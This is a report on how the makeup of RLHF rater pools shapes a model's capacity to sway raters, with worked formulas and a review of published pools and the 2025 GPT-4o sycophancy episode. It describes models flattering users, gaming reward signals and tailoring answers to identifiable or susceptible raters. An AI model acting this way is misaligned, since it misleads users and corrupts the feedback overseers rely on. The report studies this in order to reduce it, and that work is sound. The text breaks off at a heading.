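# Rater Pools and Sycophancy: How the Number, Choice and Visibility of Raters Affect a Model's Power to Sway Them

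## How ratings train a model, and three ways a model can sway its raters

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or safe, so developers train it further, and much of this training uses ratings. People score or compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is anyone who supplies a score or comparison, whether a paid contractor, a volunteer or a user who presses a thumbs-up button. A rater pool is all the raters whose ratings are used in one training run or one evaluation.

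Ratings are an imperfect measure of quality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes positive human feedback as "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour", subject to the errors and biases of the people who give it. A model can therefore raise its ratings by answering better or by influencing its raters. Anyone setting up a rater pool has to consider whether a small, fixed group whom the model can tell apart is easier to influence than a large, changing, anonymous one. The answer depends largely on how ratings reach the model.

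### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a model for its opinion of a business plan for a bread-subscription bakery. The plan reads well, but its forecast assumes that no subscriber ever cancels, and ordinary cancellations would wipe out the profit. The model writes two answers, and a rater reads both and picks one. Answer A points out the missing cancellations and reworks the forecast. Answer B praises the plan and suggests a catchier name for the product.

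A single choice teaches little, so developers collect many thousands and fit a second model to them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, its estimate of how well raters would like that answer. The most common recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices by a formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If they are equal, raters should pick A half the time. If A leads by one point, they should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

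The main model then answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, this can lead the model to produce odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. A weight, β, sets how heavily the penalty counts.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole training procedure for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time; nine answers yield 36 pairwise comparisons. The comparison data covered some 33,000 prompts. The final stage used 31,000 prompts and no human ratings, so the raters influenced the main model at that stage only through the reward model. The main model was trained toward whatever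 the reward model had learned from them, whether it reflected good judgement or haste. The reward model received the prompt and the answer but not the rater's name, so it could learn only the pool's average preferences, except where the prompt itself revealed who the rater was.

The cycle can repeat, with raters comparing the latest model's answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a typical contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. If the same people rate throughout, each round of training can fit the model more closely to their particular tastes.

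Some developers leave out parts of this loop. Direct Preference Optimization, for instance, trains the main model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that almost all the same questions about raters still apply.

A bigger change is to train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that this feedback costs the provider nothing but usually concerns one answer at a time, so the paired-comparison method does not directly fit. The rater is also now the person who wrote the prompt, and the model's input includes the conversation so far.

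An AI judge, a language model that scores or compares another model's answers, can replace the human rater. Lambert's *Lecture 7* estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI preference less than a cent. AI feedback has become the default, though the leading laboratories still use human preferences, and the mix used for the latest models is not public. Some AI judges choose between two answers, as a person would. Others mark one answer against a written rubric. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion in turn, and a weighted sum of those decisions becomes the reward. A criterion such as "notices that the forecast leaves out cancellations" would lower Answer B's reward, but the rubric would include it only if its writer had also noticed the omission.

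### Sway and sycophancy

Swaying a rater means raising a rating without improving the quality it should measure. Answer B sways a rater who picks it for its warmth. An answer that explains cancellations in plain words because the baker is new to accounting may also earn a higher rating, but it does so by being better. This distinction needs a stated standard. Coyne observes that a rater asked only "which do you prefer?" may not be giving evidence about anything, in which case swaying the rater is hard to distinguish from giving a better answer.

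A model can sway its raters without planning to. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish between incentive, intent, covertness and harm, which people often lump together as "manipulation". A system has an incentive for a behaviour whenever that behaviour raises its reward in training, but it may never find the behaviour if it has limited data or too little training. Sway can occur with or without intent, covertness or harm.

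Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or flattering someone when correction or qualification is called for. Narrower definitions are common. The best-known one, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, covers answers that favour the user's beliefs over the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement with a false claim and direct praise as separate behaviours, and counts only cases in which the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly. By that test, Answer B is sycophantic only if the model can spot the missing cancellations when asked neutrally, and is otherwise a sign of incompetence. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word because a sycophant flatters for advantage and a language model has no interests to advance. This is a fair objection about motives, but the word can still describe a pattern of output.

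The two ideas overlap but are not the same. A confident tone or a long answer can sway a rater without flattery, and flattery aimed at the author of the bakery plan may not sway a contractor who is reading a stranger's plan and has no stake in it. Because of sycophancy, Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, inspired the question.

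### How training rewards influence that nobody asked for

A slight preference for flattery among raters can produce a model that nearly always flatters, even if no rater wants one. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters choose the flattering answer over the critical one 60 times in 100. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering answer then scores about 0.4 points higher. Suppose also that the starting model flatters in 20% of its answers, and that all flattering answers score the same, as do all critical ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which training multiplies the odds of each answer by an exponential of its score. In that case, the share of flattering answers rises to 27% with a heavy penalty on drift from the starting model (β = 1), and to about 94% with a light one (β = 0.1).

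Something similar happened in public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the resulting responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

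The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from a product with 500 million weekly users, and users in a trial liked the new model. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The episode shows that a very large source of ratings does not protect against answers that most people enjoy, though one episode with several causes cannot settle how large a pool should be.

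### Three kinds of influence

*General influence* works on most raters because it relies on what most people enjoy. In the bakery case, the answer opens with assured praise, calls the plan a strong foundation and does not challenge the forecast. A retired teacher, a student and a software engineer might all rate it higher for this. The model needs no information about any of them, and replacing them with three similar people would change nothing.

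*Pool-specific influence* sways the average rating of one pool through tastes or errors peculiar to that pool. Suppose the pool is 15 contractors who used to write advertising copy. They like a sharp section on branding and rarely check arithmetic, so the reward model learns to score branding advice highly, and the main model fills its reviews with it. The same advice would not sway a pool of bookkeepers. Here too, the model needs no information about who is rating on a given day, because the reward model already reflects the pool's taste.

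Ouyang and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much a reward model picks up from its own raters. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the held-out group. The gap is small, and a separate set of raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT‑3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. But the five groups had all passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so a taste common to the whole pool would not show up in the gap. The test also measured only how well reward models predict raters' choices, which doesn't show how easily a model could sway them.

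*Rater-specific influence* differs from rater to rater, so the model needs some clue about who is rating. For example, two people might each submit the bakery plan and rate the reply. One mentions her 20 years running a café and her impatience with consultants. The other asks for the brutal truth. The model defers to the first person's experience and gives the second a stern lecture about the logo. The harsh reply sways its rater as much as the deferential one does, since both people come away satisfied without hearing about cancellations.

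*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of interaction context from 38 users and found that this context made models mirror a user's views more only when they could accurately infer those views. General over-agreement also tended to rise with context about the user, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stored memory profile, but in Llama 4 Scout it rose by 15% even with synthetic context that came from no user. The study tested conversations with finished models, not training runs, but the results suggest that hiding who someone is would limit the mirroring of views more reliably than general agreeableness.

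### Five properties of a pool

"Small, fixed and identifiable" combines several properties that can vary separately. "Small" may refer to the total number of raters or to the few who do most of the rating. "Fixed" refers to how quickly raters come and go, and "identifiable" to what information about them is available to the model. The phrase doesn't cover what kinds of people the raters are, although those in a small pool recruited through one vendor will often be similar to one another.

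InstructGPT's rater pool was small, and the researchers worked closely with it throughout the project, answering questions in a shared chat room. But the raters were largely anonymous to the model, except where they had written prompts themselves, because most prompts came from customers and the reward model wasn't given raters' names. Users who give a thumbs up or down in a chat product are a huge, shifting crowd, but each may have told the model a great deal before rating it. So neither group fits the usual contrast between small, known pools and large, anonymous ones. Coyne's list of design decisions about raters covers their number, qualifications, representativeness and removal, but not what the model can infer about them.

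| Property | Meaning | Influence it could plausibly change |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How many people rate | Pool-specific: one person's odd taste counts for less in a larger average, though a taste that nearly everyone shares survives |
| Concentration of work | How unevenly the ratings fall among those people | Pool-specific: a few heavy contributors can make a large pool behave like a small one |
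| Composition | Who the raters are and what they tend to notice | General, if the raters check claims that most people let pass; pool-specific, if they share a background |
| Turnover | How quickly new raters replace old ones | Pool-specific, if the newcomers have different tastes; rater-specific, because tactics that fit one person lose their use when that person leaves |
| Identifiability | Whether anything in the model's input sets one rater apart from another | Rater-specific: without a clue, the model can play only to the average |

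These are expectations based on how training works, and the properties also interact. If 30 people provide 30,000 ratings, the model gets a thousand examples of each person's taste, compared with ten if 3,000 people provide them. A small pool could therefore make rater-specific influence easier to learn, but only if the model can tell the raters apart. This influence is also possible in a large pool if the model can recognise types of rater. Williams and colleagues' models learned from contextual cues which simulated users were susceptible. Even a type that makes up a small share of a very large pool can still provide many examples.

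## Describing a pool: how many raters there are and who does most of the work

Size and concentration are the easiest of a pool's five properties to measure, because a developer only has to count raters and their ratings. Many accounts of a model's training give only the number of raters, which can mislead. If 100 people sign up and one supplies 90% of the ratings, the reward model will mostly learn that person's taste.

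### The effective number of raters

The effective number of raters corrects a headcount for unequal work. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the share of the ratings that each rater supplied, so that the n shares add up to 1. Then:

effective number of raters = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If everyone does the same amount of work, the answer is the number of raters. In the example above, where one person does 90% of the work and 99 people split the rest evenly, the answer is about 1.2. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

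The sum of squares is the chance that two ratings drawn at random came from the same person. It also determines how well a pool averages out personal quirks. Suppose raters' fondness for branding advice varies independently from person to person, with variance σ². The pool's average fondness then has variance σ² × (s₁² + … + sₙ²), which is σ² divided by the effective number. So a pool of 100 people with an effective number of 18 averages out quirks only as well as 18 people who share the work equally.

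The formula does not measure how similar the raters' tastes are. Fifty former copywriters who each do the same amount of work have an effective number of 50, however alike their tastes.

Researchers seldom publish every rater's share, but they sometimes report how much the busiest raters did, and this is enough to set a ceiling. If k people supply a fraction c of the ratings and m others supply the rest, the effective number is highest when the work is equal within each group. It therefore cannot exceed:

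1 / (c²/k + (1 − c)²/m)

Adding people to the less active group raises this ceiling only slowly, and never beyond k/c².

### Four early pools

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that searched the web before answering and learned from 56 contractors. Ten came from the freelance marketplace Upwork and supplied about a quarter of the data, and the other 46 came through the data vendor Surge AI. The five busiest contractors supplied about half of the data, so k = 5, c = 0.5 and m = 51, and the effective number is at most about 18. It could even be below 5 if one person did 46% of the work and the other 55 did about 1% each, since the top five would still account for about half.

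These figures describe all the data, including about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and about 21,500 comparisons. Only the comparisons trained the reward model. If "half the data" means half of the combined total, the top five may have supplied anywhere from 36% to 64% of the comparisons. The ceiling for comparisons alone could then be as high as 30 or as low as 12. Nakano and colleagues also surveyed everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks. Three rounds drew 41 responses in total, or about 14 a round, which is consistent with a minority doing most of the tasks, although some people may not have replied.

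Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. They describe the hiring but not how the work was split, so we can say only that it was spread over at most about 40 people. The contractors wrote example answers, ranked the model's answers and carried out the main evaluations, so any taste they shared could affect both the training and the main evaluations.

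Raters' shares of the work in this pool should also be measured in rankings rather than comparisons. Ranking nine answers produces six times as many comparisons as ranking four, but the training procedure gave each ranking equal weight, so a rater's influence depends on their share of the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues limited each customer account to 200 prompts. A similar cap on ratings per rater would directly limit how much of the work any one rater does.

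For an early assistant at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They report a figure of about 80% for three different things:

- When the researchers first reviewed their MTurk workers, the most prolific ones, roughly 20 people, accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and drew up a list of those they wanted to keep.
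- Across the project, MTurk workers as a whole supplied about 80% of the data, and Upwork workers supplied the rest.
- The researchers regularly sent high-priority tasks to about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from each site. The MTurk half usually supplied 80–85% of this group's comparisons in a given week.

If 20 people supply 80% of the data in equal parts, each has a 4% share, and their squared shares add up to 0.032. The effective number is then at most about 31, however many others share the remaining 20%. The weekly figures suggest a lower ceiling for the select group, about 22 if 15 people supply 80% of the comparisons and another 15 supply 20%.

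Pay probably contributed to this imbalance. MTurk paid by the task and Upwork by the hour, and Bai and colleagues observed that MTurk workers took on more work and had an incentive to keep conversations short. The pool's membership also changed during the project. In the last phase, the researchers retrained the model roughly every week for about five weeks and had crowdworkers rate each new version. The select workers probably did most of this rating, since the occasional workers mainly worked on provoking harmful answers, which was not part of that phase. A few dozen people may therefore have repeatedly rated models trained on their own earlier choices.

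Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest available preference. A hesitant rater would therefore account for a smaller share of the training data than of the comparisons made. The effective number of raters should be calculated from the ratings that remain after such filtering.

More than 70 college-educated crowdworkers labelled BeaverTails, a safety data set from Peking University. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *BEAVERTAILS* about 362,000 comparisons for helpfulness and as many for harmlessness, or roughly 5,000 per person on each measure. A quality-control department re-evaluated the crowdworkers' judgements. If a handful of reviewers can overturn ratings, their standards affect the whole data set, but a count of the raters doesn't include them.

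### Larger pools

Some later data sets spread the work across many more raters. PRISM, a collection of rated conversations focused on values, has 1,500 raters, and Community Alignment, which Meta researchers collected in five countries, has 3,603. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares both with Anthropic's data, for which it counts 115 raters. If 20 of those 115 did 80% of the work across the whole data set, the effective number of raters would be at most 31, compared with at most 20 if those 20 had done all the work.

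| Pool | Raters | Average work per rater | Ceiling on effective number | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | about 385 comparisons | about 18 (all data) | Mostly Reddit users |
| InstructGPT | about 40 | about 800 rankings | about 40 | Mostly customers |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 115 | about 1,470 comparisons | about 31, if the early shares held | The raters |
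| BeaverTails | over 70 | about 5,000 comparisons on each of two measures | the headcount | Mostly authors of an earlier safety data set |
| PRISM | 1,500 | about 18 comparisons | 1,500 | The raters |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | about 65 comparisons | 3,603 | Researchers and raters |

The average rater in Anthropic's pool made more than 20 times as many comparisons as the average rater in Community Alignment. This difference would matter if a model could tell the raters apart.

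For PRISM and Community Alignment, the ceiling on the effective number of raters is the headcount, but the true figure may not be far below it. The median rater made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, both close to the average. When a few raters make most of the comparisons, the average is usually well above the median. This is only a hint, because many raters who did very little could offset one very busy rater in the average. But Zhang and colleagues note that both data sets are disaggregated, meaning that each rating can be traced to an individual (unnamed) rater, so anyone can calculate the effective number exactly. Anthropic's data set isn't disaggregated, so outsiders can only estimate a ceiling.

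The choice of training examples can change a pool's effective number even after all the ratings have been collected. MultiPref, a data set with 227 raters, has four ratings for each of its 10,461 comparisons, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. To simulate ordinary training with this data set, *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how to learn from the strength of preferences, picked one rating per comparison, grouped the ratings by rater and added whole groups until it had the desired amount of data. Using half the data in this way leaves out many of the raters, whereas picking half of the ratings at random would keep nearly all of them, with fewer ratings each.

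Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, is at the other extreme from a hired team because anyone can vote. A few enthusiasts may return every day, so the number of votes is a poor guide to the number of people. Estimating the effective number of raters requires linking votes from the same person, which the site can do without sharing those links with the models.

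### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now rely less on general crowdworkers and more on specialists. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. One of the largest, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large general-purpose models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Mercor's contractors include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates, who assess models' answers in their own fields.

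A marketplace's size is a poor guide to the size of any one rater pool. Mercor claims more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. The company says about 30,000 work in a given week, according to a Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The feature also follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a single Mercor project and found several hundred people working on it. A developer should therefore ask a vendor how many of its experts will rate the developer's own model.

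Katya's project also shows how abruptly a pool can change. It paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Managers called the customer only "the client", so she never learned whose model she was helping to train. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory session. Katya worked until she had to sleep because she worried that this job would vanish too. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that shares can become uneven when work arrives in bursts, because people who are free and anxious to earn may do much of it before others have started.

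A large pool can also be small for any one subject if its raters specialise. Suppose 300 specialists are split evenly among 20 fields and all do the same amount of work. The effective number is 300 for the whole pool but only 15 for each field. The model's answers about tax will reflect the tastes of 15 accountants, and the other 285 people will do little to average out those tastes. A developer should therefore calculate the effective number for each subject as well as for the whole pool.

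Much of this specialist work no longer involves choosing between answers. The people on Katya's project wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria for a good answer. If an AI judge uses one of those lists to score answers, the list's author influences every score without rating any answers. One list might govern thousands of scores during training. The developer can apply the same formula to these authors, using the share of scores that each author's criteria governed. Simply counting lists would treat one used once the same as one used constantly.

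### What companies disclose

System cards, which laboratories publish alongside new models, would be a natural place to describe a rater pool. The broadest evidence on what companies disclose, there and elsewhere, comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41, although the researchers had also changed the questions and made several of them stricter. Companies tended to do poorly on how they acquire training data, according to a summary from the Stanford centre that runs the project (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) had already identified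 data labour as an area in which most or all developers disclosed little.

A company could get a perfect score on the 2025 Index without revealing its pool's effective number, or even whether 30 people or 3,000 had rated its model. For data newly produced by people, the Index covers the five largest sources, the instructions, and the workers' pay, location and labour protections, but not how many people took part, how unevenly they shared the work or how long they stayed.

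Research papers often give more detail about the number of raters, as the early pools show, than about the reasons for it. Coyne surveyed well-known papers on training from human feedback and found that technical reports often justify their choice of raters only in part or not at all. Without a stated reason, an outsider cannot tell whether a small pool was chosen deliberately, for example to get careful work from trusted people, or resulted from who accepted the most tasks.

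### What to record about a pool

A developer can gather most of the missing facts cheaply, because paying raters already requires a record of who did what. The following would let someone else judge the pool:

- How many people supplied the ratings that the developer actually used, after any filtering. Reviewers who can change ratings and authors of scoring criteria need separate counts.
- The effective number of raters, overall and for each main subject, and the combined share of the five busiest. If training gave some ratings more weight than others, the shares should reflect those weights.
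- How much the pool changed. One simple measure is the proportion of each round's ratings that came from people who had also rated in an earlier round.
- Where the raters came from, including the vendor or website, countries, qualifications, any screening test, and whether pay was by the hour or by the task.
- Whether raters wrote the prompts they rated, and for what share of the data.
- What the main model and the reward model received along with each prompt, such as a name, an account number, earlier conversations or a stored profile of the user.

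Turnover needs its own entry because the effective number for a whole project can be the same with or without it. Suppose a project runs for six weeks, and each week ten new people share the work equally. The effective number for the project is 60, but each weekly update of the model relied on only ten people. If the same 60 people had shared the work equally every week, the effective number would also be 60, but every update would have reflected the same people's tastes.

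None of this requires publishing anyone's name. An entry for the bakery-plan reviews might read, with invented figures: "The 48,000 comparisons came from 210 raters (effective number 64), and the five busiest supplied 18%. Questions about accounting had 14 raters (effective number 6). In the final round, 70% of ratings came from people who had rated before. Raters were recruited through one vendor in three countries and paid by the hour. They wrote none of the prompts, and neither model received names, account numbers or earlier conversations." A reader could see that accounting is the weak point, because a group equivalent to six people would have to catch the missing cancellations.

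## Choosing how many raters

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 ratings of business-plan reviews, either 1,000 each from ten people or ten each from 1,000 people. The ratings from ten people would teach the reward model much less about people in general, because each person's later ratings partly repeat their earlier ones. For example, a rater who likes branding advice in the first review will probably still like it in the thousandth.

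### What repeated ratings are worth

Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview many people in a few neighbourhoods, since neighbours tend to resemble one another. They measure the loss with the design effect, a formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965 and that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to test data in which several texts come from the same person. If each person gives n ratings, then approximately:

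design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of unrelated ratings that would be equally informative.

In an invented example, raters compare two equally good reviews of the bakery plan, one with branding advice and one without. On average, people choose the branding version half the time, but individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, so one person might choose it 70% of the time and another 30%. A fifty-fifty choice has a variance of 0.25. Differences between people account for 0.04 of this (0.2 squared), and each person's variation from one choice to the next accounts for the other 0.21. So ρ is 0.04/0.25, or 0.16.

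With ten people, the design effect is about 161, and their 10,000 ratings are worth about 62 unrelated ones. With 1,000 people, the design effect is 2.44, and 10,000 ratings are worth about 4,100 unrelated ones. Paying the ten people for more ratings would add almost no information, because on this question their ratings can never be worth more than 62.5 unrelated ones.

The loss from using a small pool is this large only where people differ, as they do on matters of taste. If the question is whether a forecast adds up correctly, ρ may be close to zero, and ten competent people will do nearly as well as 1,000.

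A developer who treats the ten people's ratings as 10,000 separate opinions will also be overconfident, because the calculated margin of error will be almost 13 times too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which correct for this kind of overlap, when test questions come in related groups. The same correction works when one person gives many ratings.

### How often raters agree

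Developers seldom publish ρ, but they often publish how frequently two people choose the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that the InstructGPT raters who supplied training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group who supplied none. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found 72% agreement among raters and 73% among the researchers. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who rated its early assistant only about 63% of the time, though Anthropic had not selected those workers for agreement.

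Later figures are similar. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on which answer is more helpful and 86% on which is less harmful. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, reports an average of 67% agreement between each rater and the others.

Raw percentages can mislead because people sometimes agree by luck. Chance-corrected measures adjust for this:

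corrected agreement = (observed − expected by chance) / (1 − expected by chance)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If raters choose between two answers in random order, chance gives 50%, so InstructGPT's 72.6% becomes 0.45 and Anthropic's 63% becomes 0.26. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its authors agreed with their raters on 46% of summaries. Those raters were choosing the best of four texts, so chance gives 25% and the corrected figure is 0.28, slightly above Anthropic's even though the raw percentage is much lower.

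*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that the standard measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa compares two raters and bases its estimate on how often each one uses each label. Scott's pi pools the two raters' label frequencies, and Fleiss' kappa extends the pooled method to more than two ratings per item. Suppose one rater marks 10% of reviews as containing a serious error, another marks 30%, and they agree on 80% of reviews. Cohen's kappa is then 0.41 and Scott's pi is 0.38. The difference is small here, but developers should still say which measure they used.

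None of these figures directly shows how many raters a developer needs. Two people may disagree because their tastes differ or because both choose carelessly, and only differences in taste make new raters more useful than extra ratings from the old ones. A developer can separate taste from carelessness by asking people to judge some pairs twice. In the branding example, raters would agree with each other 50% of the time and with their own earlier choices 58% of the time. For a choice between two answers, the variance between raters is half the gap between these rates, here 0.04. In practice this is an upper limit on how much lasting tastes vary, because people may remember their first choice, or may disagree about one particular review without having any general preference.

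High agreement among raters does not protect against sway either. If every rater enjoys praise, they will all prefer the answer that praises the baker.

Stiennon and colleagues' data also suggest that some disagreement survives averaging. Taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, agreement would have risen to about 81%. So several raters shared some of the disagreements, perhaps because they held the same view or because the researcher had made an unusual choice.

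### A limit that more ratings cannot remove

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a result about how well a sample of raters represents a population. Suppose a developer picks m raters at random from everyone whose preferences matter, and each judges n pairs of answers. A reward model predicts their choices, and a loss between 0 and 1 measures how wrong each prediction is. Call the average loss on the collected ratings L_S and the average loss across the whole population L_D. Their Proposition 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

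|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × (W/n + B))]

The left side is the gap between how good the reward model looks and how good it is. The terms on the right are:

- **g** is ln(2/δ), the price of confidence. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and g is about 3.7.
- **W** is the variation within raters, meaning how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, on average. Because the formula divides W by n, more ratings per person reduce its effect.
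- **B** is the variation between raters, meaning how much the average loss varies from person to person. Nothing divides it by n, so only more raters can reduce its effect.

Collecting more and more ratings from each of the same raters shrinks W/n towards zero but leaves B unchanged, so the limit on the gap settles at a fixed value above zero. Adding more raters lowers the limit towards zero, roughly halving it each time the number of raters quadruples.

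The formula also shows how to divide a fixed total of m × n ratings among raters. The contribution of W depends only on the total, while the contribution of B falls as m rises. The limit is therefore lowest when each rating comes from a new rater drawn from the population.

If the variances are those from the branding example (W = 0.21, B = 0.04) and the budget is 100,000 ratings, the limit at 95% confidence is about 0.20 with 20 raters, 0.013 with 2,000 and 0.004 with 100,000. These figures are only illustrative, because W and B describe errors in prediction, not the choices themselves.

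Real rater pools break some of the result's assumptions. Contractors from one vendor are not a random sample of a model's users, so adding more of them only improves the estimate for that vendor's workforce. Proposition 1 also applies only to a single reward model that the developer fixed in advance. A second proposition covers a reward model fitted to the ratings, but its limit is looser because a flexible model can fit chance patterns.

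The advice to collect one rating per person also doesn't account for the cost of finding and training people, though Barreto and colleagues accept that collecting ratings this way may not be feasible. Stiennon and colleagues paid their raters to complete a training process, then gave them regular feedback and held office hours. Nobody could do that for 100,000 people who each rate one pair, and untrained raters might be easier to sway.

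Barreto and colleagues tested their theory with simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The training set had about 61,000 comparisons. A reward model that could adapt to individuals became better at predicting the choices of 500 new simulated raters as the number of training raters rose.

Real raters also differ in lasting ways. In *PEBS*, Raj adjusted reward-model scores for how each rater in the PRISM data set used the rating scale. This cut the error in predicting each rater's other ratings by 8.58% compared with a standard adjustment. Part of the difference between raters is harshness, which would cancel out if the same person compared two answers, but a taste for branding advice would not.

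### How training magnifies a small error

Consider again the 100,000 ratings of reviews with and without branding advice. The typical error in the pool's estimate of how often people prefer the branding version is its standard error:

standard error = √(0.04/m + 0.21/100,000)

The error is about 4.5 percentage points with 20 raters and about 0.5 percentage points with 2,000. With 20 raters, almost all of it comes from which raters happened to be chosen.

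An error of 4.5 points on one feature might not matter much, but reviews have many features besides branding advice, such as bullet points, proverbs or a closing question, and training favours whichever score well. Suppose people in general are indifferent to 1,000 features, and the pool's errors on them are independent. By chance, the pool will seem to like some of them. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of the 1,000 errors will on average be about 3.2 times the standard error. A model that finds the feature with that error will appear to gain 14.5 points with the 20-person pool but only 1.5 with the 2,000-person pool.

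Training can then turn a modest preference into a habit. The last column below uses the rule from Shapira and colleagues' idealised case, again starting from 20% of answers, with a light penalty on drift (β = 0.1).

| Raters | Ratings each | Standard error | Apparent gain from the best of 1,000 quirks | Answers with the quirk after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 4.5 points | 14.5 points | 99% |
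| 200 | 500 | 1.4 points | 4.6 points | 61% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 31% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 23% |

With 20 raters, nearly every answer the model gives ends up including a feature that people in general do not care about. The feature becomes only somewhat more common with 2,000 raters.

A bias that all raters share stays the same size in every row. The earlier 60% preference for flattery would still make about 94% of answers flattering, whether the pool has 20 raters or 100,000. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that averaging removes independent deviations around a stable preference but not a persistent shift in one direction.

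The multiplier of 3.2 depends only weakly on the number of quirks. It would be about 2.5 for 100 quirks and 3.9 for 10,000, so the number of raters matters much more. The assumption that quirks are independent also matters, because if people who like branding advice also like proverbs and bullet points, there are fewer separate quirks to find. A model could gain more than the table suggests by combining several quirks, or it might miss the best one if the reward model is too crude to register it.

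To estimate roughly how many raters to hire, a developer can divide the standard deviation between raters by the largest acceptable error and square the result. With a standard deviation of 0.2, keeping the error on a typical quirk to one percentage point takes 400 raters, and keeping it to half a point takes 1,600. These figures refer to the effective number of raters for each subject, not the headcount. WebGPT had 56 contractors, but its effective number was at most about 18 across all its data, so with this much variation between people it would have done no better than the first row of the table.

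### How many people should rate each item

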